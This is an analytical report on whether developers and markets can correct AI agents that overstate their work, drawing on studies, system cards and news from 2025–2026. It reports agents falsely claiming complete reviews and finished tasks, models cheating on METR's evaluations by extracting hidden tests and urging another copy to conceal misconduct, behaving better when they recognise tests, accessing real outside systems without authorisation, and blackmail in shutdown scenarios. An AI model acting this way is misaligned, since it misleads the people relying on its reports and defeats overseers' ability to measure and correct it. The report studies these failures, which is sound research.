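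GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 didn't object when the developer accused them of copying, even though neither had copied anything word for word. This makes a confession weaker evidence that a model already knew about a problem. A model that admits a gap as soon as someone asks may have been aware of it, may have rechecked its work, or may just be agreeing. The admission Greenblatt got by asking directly about the asynchronous code is better evidence than a response to an accusation, because his question didn't suggest an answer and the admission was true.

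Larger studies find the problem in many more models, including Sonnet 5. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review tasks, usually running each model 20 times per task, for 1,140 runs in total. The files fit within every model's context window, and the researchers asked agents to state what their review had covered. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent's report was misleading because it either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the unread files.

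The table gives the outcomes for six of the models, as a share of all their runs.

| Model | Read every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
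| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Sonnet 5 never copied a test case in the spam-filter experiment but falsely claimed a complete review in almost half of these file-review runs, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another. A more diligent model is also not always more candid. Fable 5 read every file more often than Opus 5, but when it didn't, it admitted this in only a quarter of cases, compared with 41% for Opus 5. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim but usually left the reader to assume that it had read everything, so a developer who measured only explicit false claims would rate it the best of the six models.

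Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition and ask whether the record in the agent's own context contradicts its report. The task was feasible, so inability to do the work can't explain a false report, but an agent might still have lost track of which files it had opened. Either way, the customer got a worse review, because agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

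*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build and improve other agents, provides some evidence on whether such errors are random. Nine final reports conflicted with the agent's own records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. An agent that merely lost track of its work would sometimes report failing to do something it had done. However, nine cases are few, and an honest but overconfident agent would err in the same direction. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in two cases, although the delivered file differed from every version it had run. It may well have assumed that a last edit was harmless, as human programmers often do.

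### False claims in ordinary coding

Tasks designed for testing might exaggerate the problem. Yang and colleagues instead took 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents, and compared each with the record of what the agent had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%). This figure is not directly comparable with the rate in the file reviews, because it covers every kind of claim and counts reports whose only error is minor.

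Separately, they classified 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn after a user's challenge. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what the work achieved. The agent had often done real work. In one case it merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the code to the wrong copy of the project. Other claims look like plain mistakes, such as when an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of fourteen. Nobody gains from that error, and a user noticed it immediately.

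Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes). These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. So false reports that users catch do annoy paying customers, and market correction depends on that annoyance. The data don't cover the effects of reports that nobody challenged.

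An earlier analysis by Tang and colleagues, summarised by Smyth and colleagues, examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that 22.6% of the misalignment episodes were inaccurate self-reports. According to Yang and colleagues, that share has grown over time. It could have grown because false reports became more common or because developers corrected other faults faster. The second explanation would fit the idea that the market removes obvious failures first. OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, showed large falls in deception from o3 to GPT-5.

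Better checking tools are the strongest reason for optimism here. Yang and colleagues built a detector by giving GPT-6 Astra their classification of false claims and having it check each statement against the agent's records. It caught 87% of the false claims in the real reports, compared with 60% when they asked the same model only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The detector also raised proportionally fewer false alarms. Its results probably benefited from the same researchers writing its instructions and supplying the labels used to grade it, but the gap matches Greenblatt's experience that reviewers do better when told what to look for. Such a tool can check a report only against recorded evidence, so it will help much less in disputes over whether an idea was any good.

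### When the measure of progress depends on catching cheats

Developers and outside testers also need to know how much a model can do. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

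In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. It counts a model as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

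| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest because they result from different ways of counting cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three properly, cheats to a passing result on five and fails two. If an evaluator catches all the cheating and counts it as failure, the success rate is 30%. Discarding the five tasks where the model cheated gives three out of five, or 60%, based on only half the tasks. Counting them as successes gives 80%.

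Suppose the evaluator follows the strict rule but catches only three of the five cheats. The measured success rate is 50%, although the model's ability hasn't changed. A model that learned to hide its cheating would appear to have improved. The strict rule can also underestimate a model, since one that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR's figure of 11.3 hours could therefore overstate or understate what Sol can do, and METR did not treat any of the three estimates as reliable. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

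METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so open. OpenAI had found incidents inside the company and shared them, and METR reasoned that monitoring able to catch these faults would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. But METR also said it could become more worried if future models showed much less undesirable behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The incidents included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. On METR's reasoning, a fall in visible faults alone wouldn't show whether correction had worked or models had become better at concealment.

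METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

### Research that its own authors would reject

Hidden tests can settle some disputes in software, but open-ended research offers much less to check against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and additional computing power for experiments. Because the original researchers were best placed to judge the results, an author of each paper then reviewed the agent's version.

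One question was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, which they defined as misrepresenting experiments or data to support a more compelling conclusion. The agents began with attractive claims and abandoned them when experiments went badly. Subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five before the final draft. Before the experiment, seven of eleven collaborators had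 expected the agent to cherry-pick results, and four had expected it to misreport an experiment's success.

Both agents failed mainly in judgement. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small or artificial tests. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". A research manager who believed the overstated conclusion might drop a promising line of work. Training the agent to disclose its results more fully would not have solved the problem, because it had reported its experiments openly but concluded too much from them.

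The agents sent drafts to AI reviewers and received warnings. Their own review tool never recommended acceptance over some fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by narrowing claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. One outside review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports, which looks a little like selecting the most flattering evidence. Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, because it gave the agents a finished paper without an answer to the question.

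Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same weaknesses. But Sol registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one, although it had cheated often in METR's tests. The difference may come from the tasks, since only METR's had a hidden scoring program to exploit, or from the instructions. One run is too few to tell, but it suggests that a model's dishonesty varies with the setting, so a developer can't measure it just once.

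Two papers are also a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate itself, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents had to produce a paper and could not instead report that they had made no progress. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research.

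The expert reviewers were also unusually well qualified, having spent months on the same questions. A manager who delegates research often does so because nobody on the team has that time. The AI reviewers raised many of the experts' main criticisms but mixed them with numerous minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper, because neither agent produced a good one for comparison.

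## Safety results when the developer is also the customer

A firm that acts on bad research usually bears most of the damage itself, but an AI company that acts on a mistaken safety result may not. The company commissions the tests, decides whether they are good enough and profits from a favourable result, while much of the harm from a wrong one may fall on outsiders or come years later. An alignment result is also a credence good, meaning that buyers can't easily judge its quality even after they have used it, so a first year without visible failures doesn't confirm that the result was correct.

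Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model earns its developer 10 and that a dangerous fault would cause harm worth 200. Through lawsuits and lost sales, the developer would bear a tenth of that harm, or 20. If p is the probability that the model has the fault, the developer gains on average from a release whenever 20p is less than 10, so it can accept a risk of up to 50%. If everyone's losses count, 200p must be less than 10, and the acceptable risk falls to 5%. (This leaves out what customers gain from the model.)

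The developer also has too little reason to pay for better tests. At p = 20%, it would release the model. A perfect test would stop that release one time in five, each time saving the developer 20 in losses but costing it 10 in earnings. The test is therefore worth 2 to the developer, but 38 if everyone's losses count.

Some commercial pressure favours honest models. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, said in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* that a business buying AI needs it to tell staff the truth, particularly when they don't want to hear it. AI companies have the same need because they use their own models for research. But Greenblatt argues in his Redwood Research essay that models overselling their work harms safety research more than capabilities research, which has clearer feedback. He thinks the difference is modest now but will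 grow once developers have fixed the faults that cost them most.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Testers usually estimate evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's chain of thought mentions being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reportedly found in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

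The table gives later rates from OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it answers.

| Tester and setting | Model | Runs that mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
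| Apollo, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

OpenAI had both Astra and Sol continue 54,218 of the company's internal coding tasks in simulation. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. To check whether Astra had behaved better because it recognised the simulation, OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also showed a judging model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated session 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. These checks make it less likely that the models could recognise the simulation, but the first check misses cases where a model recognised it without writing that down.

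Some arithmetic shows why it matters if a model recognises a test without writing that it has. Suppose the model recognises the test in a share a of runs, behaves perfectly in those, and misbehaves in a share m of the others. The tester then observes a misbehaviour rate of (1 − a)m. If a is 50%, the true rate outside tests, m, is twice the measured one, which a careful reader can allow for. If a is 99%, the true rate is a hundred times the measured one.

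In one of Apollo's tests, a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Astra falsified labels as often as Sol when it didn't suspect a test, it would have had to recognise the test in about 99.5% of runs to produce that result. Astra mentioned being tested far less often than that, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Apollo, which had three days to test Astra in six environments, concluded more cautiously that low rates of misbehaviour there were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

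It is hard to establish how much evaluation awareness models leave unmentioned. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it inside six open-weight models, whose internal activity outsiders can record. They used 16 pairs of prompts, one addressed to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in each model's activity across the pairs. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activity lay in the direction of that average difference. In every model, at the best layer, the scores separated real conversations from test questions with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a method puts a random pair, one example of each kind, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

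The models seldom mentioned a test. On questions from an honesty benchmark, a judging model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Prompts with more test-like internal scores were hardly more likely to produce a mention, with correlations below 0.19. This doesn't prove that models notice tests and keep quiet, because the internal scores may partly reflect differences in topic and style between real conversations and test questions. The prompts in the second comparison also all came from one benchmark, so they varied less, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, testers can't safely assume that a model hasn't noticed a test just because it doesn't mention one.

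Anthropic's system cards describe the same difficulty. Anthropic reported significantly more mentions of being tested from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models. In June 2026, it wrote that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was significant and "not always verbalized". According to Heidari and colleagues, who cite an Anthropic document, one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluation so often.

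Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises with a simulated internet. Astra took malicious action against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI had found no such attacks in its own test of a similar temptation. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes its surroundings are simulated, AISI's result overstates the danger. AISI is still investigating because other developers' models have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before acting.

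### The dispute over system cards

Greenblatt found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much more misaligned in everyday work than he would have expected from a naive reading of Anthropic's descriptions, including its system cards. He attributes some of the difference to the unusual ways he uses the models, and suggests that Anthropic may also have fitted them too closely to its own metrics and its staff's experience of using them. He thinks these don't explain everything, and that commercial incentives to understate problems, or other biases, might account for the rest.

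These explanations have different remedies. If the difference comes from unusual use, other demanding customers will notice it and can complain. If Anthropic relied too much on its own metrics, it needs better tests, and its staff may not know that anything is wrong. Commercial bias would be harder to correct from inside the company, because the same incentives would affect whether the company looks for it. Greenblatt can't tell from his own use how much each contributes, and he says it is unclear how misleading Anthropic's communication was.

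Greenblatt thanks Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, among many others for comments or discussion, which doesn't mean that Leike agrees with him. According to Transformer, Leike has said that frontier models become more aligned with every iteration, but he concedes that researchers are still working on "easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process for deciding on releases was breaking down.

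Anthropic later acknowledged a serious failure in its own testing. Its June system card had rated Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in behaviour and more aligned than other developers' models. On July 30 the company disclosed that Mythos 5 and other Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic at first saw these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the real internet as a simulation.

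After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It also admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The earlier comparison with rival models could still be correct, since every developer's models might have the same problem. But a customer who read it as a statement about absolute safety would have been misled.

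The first explanation was also more comfortable for Anthropic, because a misconfigured test is easier to fix than a model's motives. Anthropic voluntarily replaced it with a less flattering one, which is evidence that a developer can correct its own pleasing conclusion. But it did so only after real intrusions forced it to look again.

OpenAI's launch of Astra started a similar argument. Transformer criticised the company for calling Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model" when the evidence for its alignment was questionable. Greenblatt said he wasn't encouraged to see specific kinds of misbehaviour fall from high rates to almost zero, because he thought this suggested that OpenAI was suppressing particular problems without changing the drives behind them.

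If he is right, Astra should do much worse on tests that OpenAI hadn't prepared for. OpenAI built two such tests after it finished training the model. In one, Astra never tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal. In the other, models met ordinary warnings and access restrictions in office work. Sol looked for a way round them in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. So the improvement extended to situations that OpenAI couldn't have trained on directly, although Astra still showed a good deal of the old behaviour in the second test. The situations were mostly low-stakes, and neither test rules out that Astra recognised what OpenAI was measuring.

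### Alignment research that a program can score

Developers could run many more safety experiments if AI systems did the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this through Anthropic's fellows programme in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten alignment failures, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and social bias. Four of the ten are close to this report's subject: sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

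For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. If a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the distance to perfection that the training had closed:

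closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 60% with an ordinary average but zero with a geometric mean. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on one benchmark and neglecting another. This mattered because methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

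The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This strongly supports part of the optimist's case, namely that failures that please an overseer can become cheap to reduce once somebody has built a good measure of them. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. But in two separate runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

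The conditions of the comparison with people favored the agents, which weakens the result. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours but could not test an idea and revise it, while the agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high even if the agents have no special talent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

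In its public summary, Anthropic gives a more flattering comparison, in which the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The 85% averages the best methods from several runs, while the 20% averages six people's ideas. Anthropic also mentions that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, so the human proposal must have closed about two thirds of the gap.

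Anthropic also says that the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. Scores for following instructions, which Anthropic reports only in the full study's appendix, fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so the methods passed, but this check could miss losses of up to roughly 11 to 13 points. If the ten results were independent and training had no effect, the chance of all ten falling would be about one in a thousand. They aren't fully independent, because several started from the same model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss of capability.

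Some agents tried to game the scoring. After the runs, another copy of Opus 4.8 read the agents' records and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent just repeated an earlier method, hoping for a lucky score. In the other 13, the agent tried to use forbidden data or mislead the reviewing model. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 as successful methods, although one lucky repeat reached the top three in its group. The true number of attempts may be higher, since this check relied partly on what the agents wrote in their reasoning.

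Claude also did much of the judging. Opus 4.8 approved the code and looked for cheating, while Sonnet 4.6 conducted and graded the conversations used as a final test. Anthropic has also used its own models to rate its R&D automation index, a measure of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Models from one family may miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent judges. The benchmarks with fixed scoring rules avoid this problem.

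In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. This result is weaker evidence of better behaviour elsewhere than the main study's result, because Sonnet 5 was working to improve the model's score on the simulated conversations, which the main study had used as a separate test.

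Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that somebody can already measure. New or rare failures have no benchmark, and others may appear only after days of work, which would leave agents with far fewer attempts. Scoring also moves human judgement earlier, to the point when researchers decide what the benchmark should count. The open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues set had no such score, and expert reviewers rejected the results.

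### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deception than in the previous model. In some tests, the new model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

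Holding the model back had a commercial cost. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was more capable on complex tasks than its predecessor and less likely to stop before finishing. Unfinished work is a common complaint about agents, so customers might well have liked the new model. But the cost was limited because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use further training to reward the right behaviour.

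The pessimist has to accept that OpenAI acted against a deceptive model before any customer could complain. But it is unclear from the press accounts how much the deception contributed to the decision. An agent that uses outside services without permission can embarrass its developer within days, and OpenAI had just spent months dealing with such incidents. It might have released a model that stayed within its limits and only overstated its work.

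OpenAI faced several pressures to shelve the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* lists a lawsuit that Florida's attorney general had filed in June, his request for an injunction on new models, and a Senate hearing on rogue agents due that week. A release could also have hurt OpenAI's reputation and its sales to businesses that need agents to respect limits. Competition favored a release, since Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day. OpenAI's leaders may also have believed that releasing the model would be wrong. Altman had called for slower AI development earlier that month.

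OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, despite mixed results on deception, helps a little to separate these explanations. The company's promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch did not prevent that release. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, and courts and legislators were paying attention, which suggests that outside pressure mattered. But the later model was also more capable, and its deception may have increased much more. The press accounts don't include figures that would settle this.

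OpenAI's decision to shelve the model also depended on tests that had caught the deception. If the model had deceived users just as often but given accurate reports whenever it recognised a test, OpenAI would have had no reason to shelve it.

### Checks that buyers do not supply

Outside auditors can look for problems that neither customers nor the developer have noticed, and preparing for an audit can also uncover them. Anthropic had engaged METR to investigate three cases of unauthorised access, and found a fourth while assembling records for it, in transcripts that its own search had missed. The agreement lets METR see a wide range of records and lets employees share confidential information for an initial eight weeks. This is close to embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with continuing access. Apollo, by contrast, had three days with Astra, and it could not read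 Sol's chain of thought for comparison. Even an auditor with good access isn't independent if the developer chooses it, can end the arrangement or must approve what it publishes, as OpenAI did with METR's report on Sol. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, which would take that choice away from the company. Auditors would still need a standard to apply. Researchers told Transformer that they knew of no public benchmark for deciding whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research on its own, and no agreement on what would be good enough.

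## What the evidence implies for systems that people cannot check

Suppose customers give a developer's AI 1,000 jobs, and it overstates its results on 200 of them. Customers notice 80% of these failures and complain about all 160. The developer retrains the AI on the complaints, which removes 90% of the kind of failure customers noticed, so complaints fall from 160 to 16 per 1,000 jobs. If the retraining has no effect on the kind they missed, which accounts for the other 40, total failures fall from 200 to 56.

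If the work is harder to judge and customers notice only 10% of failures, complaints again fall by 90%, from 20 to 2, but actual failures fall only from 200 to 182.

Both results assume no transfer, so the repair reaches only the failures that customers notice. With full transfer it also removes 90% of the unnoticed ones, which leaves 20 failures in either case. If d is the detection share and t is transfer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the number of failures left is

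200 × [1 − 0.9 × (d + t(1 − d))]

| Detection share | Transfer | Complaints | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 160 → 16 | 56 |
| 80% | Half | 160 → 16 | 38 |
| 80% | Full | 160 → 16 | 20 |
| 10% | None | 20 → 2 | 182 |
| 10% | Half | 20 → 2 | 101 |
| 10% | Full | 20 → 2 | 20 |

A developer who watches only complaints sees the same 90% improvement in every row.

Training may also hide a failure instead of removing it. With a detection share of 80% and no transfer, 144 failures disappear from the complaints. If training only hid half of those, 128 failures would remain instead of 56, and customers would catch one in eight of them, compared with four in five before the repair.

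Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about every repair on record and still disagree about superhuman systems, mainly because they expect different amounts of transfer. Transfer matters only moderately when people notice most failures, with either 56 or 20 failures remaining depending on how much occurs. When people notice few, either 182 or 20 remain. Overseers are likely to notice fewer failures in a system that outperforms them, which puts them closer to the lower half of the table.

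OpenAI's published results allow a crude estimate of t. Between o3 and GPT-5, false claims fell by 64% to 90% on three of the company's tests, and deception in ordinary use fell by 56%. If the training had aimed only at situations like those tests, and nothing else had changed, t would be between about 0.6 and 0.9, which is encouraging. But OpenAI measured ordinary use with an automated monitor, so the estimate doesn't cover transfer to failures that neither users nor monitors notice, which are the ones in dispute.

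### A developer's need for honest reports

AI companies, like their customers, lose when their models give false reports, because they use those models for research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, takes some comfort from this. Anyone who wants to automate difficult work has to tell good output from bad, so trouble with evaluation slows research on AI capabilities as well as safety. Carlsmith expects developers to put a lot of effort into solving a problem that blocks so much valuable automation.

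This argument is better than one that relies on complaints, because the overseer is an expert who works with the model every day and can often compare the model's report with what happens next. Tools that a developer builds for its own researchers may also help customers who could never have built them.

Developers sometimes release a model with a fault they know about, though. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though its own tests showed that the model treated existing work as its own more often than GPT-5.4 did. Most cases were minor, so the decision may have been reasonable, but it suggests that a developer will accept some overstatement from a model that is otherwise more useful.

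One of three limits Carlsmith sees in his own argument is that mistakes in other fields may matter less than mistakes in safety, so a method of evaluation that is good enough for business may not be good enough for safety. A drug company, for example, can tolerate an AI that overrates one compound in fifty, because laboratory tests and trials will reject most of the bad ones. A developer about to release a superhuman system may have no such later tests.

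Better evaluation might also arrive too late. AI might automate AI research before the other sciences, and each generation of models might then speed up work on the next. In that case, most of the time for alignment research would be gone before evaluation improved in biology or physics. Carlsmith also thinks some alignment research is harder to evaluate than nearly anything companies want to automate, so the work companies do on their own evaluation problems may not solve the problem for alignment.

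### Answers that arrive late

Some work is hard to check only at first. Readers can compare a forecast, or the predictions in a strategy memo, with later events, and a program that passed review may fail in use. A developer that keeps its model's old reports can label the ones that turned out to be wrong and train on them. The experiments on hindsight feedback described earlier suggest that such training works when the outcome is known or can be simulated.

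People can detect more of a system's failures once later outcomes show whether it was right, even if nobody is cleverer than the system. This may be the best reason to think that superhuman work can be corrected. For example, an investor who doesn't understand a superhuman adviser's reasoning can still see whether she lost money.

The delay is a problem when models improve quickly. If the longest task a model can handle doubles in length every six months, then feedback that takes two years to arrive comes from tasks one-sixteenth as long as the current ones. The developer again has to rely on transfer, this time from one generation of models to another, and hope that a model trained on those old mistakes will avoid newer and subtler ones.

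Other questions, such as whether a claim about a model's inner workings makes conceptual sense, have no date by which people will know the answer. If a system might seize power only when it was sure to succeed, people could find out whether it would when it was too late to act on the answer.

### Does honesty spread?

If a model learns to be honest in general, the developer does not have to find each false report. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) presents the most substantial evidence for this from inside a developer. Early in 2025, models trained with heavy reinforcement learning deceived and cheated at high rates, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. By January 2026 he thought the memo had aged badly, because simple fixes had worked so well. One problem was agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful action on its own initiative,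 such as blackmailing someone who plans to shut it down. Anthropic added some examples, training prompts and artificial preference data aimed at this behaviour. Leike reports that the measured rate was essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Leike's main measure is automated auditing. A researcher gives an auditing model a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the target model can prevent only by harming people. The auditor then tries to make the target misbehave, and a separate model judges the conversation. Scores improved considerably between May and November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best among the Claude models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same. Anthropic also found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 unusually aware of being tested. The model became both less aware and less misaligned, so Leike thinks awareness explains little of the improvement.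 He calls the measure very imperfect but the best available.

Opus 4.5 is also one of the two models whose false claims of completion led Ryan Greenblatt to write his essay on misalignment. Leike and Greenblatt may both be describing the model correctly, because Leike's examples of audit scenarios involve serious misconduct, while the failures Greenblatt describes tended to appear late in long, loosely specified jobs. If both are right, the model improved greatly on misconduct that would embarrass Anthropic and much less on overstating its work. The auditing results then give little reason to expect much improvement to transfer between these two kinds of failure. Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay also reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, still cheated on roughly 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. Its predecessors cheated about as often, although he presumes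 that Anthropic had been trying to reduce such cheating.

In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further than Leike. He argues that models learn what people mean by good and bad from their pretraining text, and that fairly light training then pushes them towards being good. He also thinks each release cheats less than the last, and that a model that has cheated will say so when asked.

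One of Garriga-Alonso's examples comes from Apollo Research, which had a model act as a stock trader. After a hint from its managers, the model traded on inside information and covered it up. The rate of this behaviour fell almost to zero when Apollo's instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to please its manager and had guessed wrongly what the manager wanted. That may well be right, but concealing things to please a manager is itself a failure that comes from trying to please an overseer. An instruction prevents it only if the manager knows what to forbid. Greenblatt's agents sometimes falsely declared that they had finished, even though their instructions told them to say so only if it was true.

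Another of Garriga-Alonso's examples is more relevant to superhuman systems. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe, a simple classifier that detects lies from a model's internal activity instead of its words. They then rewarded the model according to the probe's output, and Garriga-Alonso reports that the rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. He had expected the model to learn to evade the probe, which Cundy and Gleave did not update during training, and was surprised that it apparently hadn't.

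A detector of this kind could raise the detection share even when no person understands the work, because it looks for signs of lying and can be used without knowing the right answer. So far the result comes from one setting, where researchers knew which statements were false and could check the detector against them. On superhuman work, they would have to trust the detector without that check.

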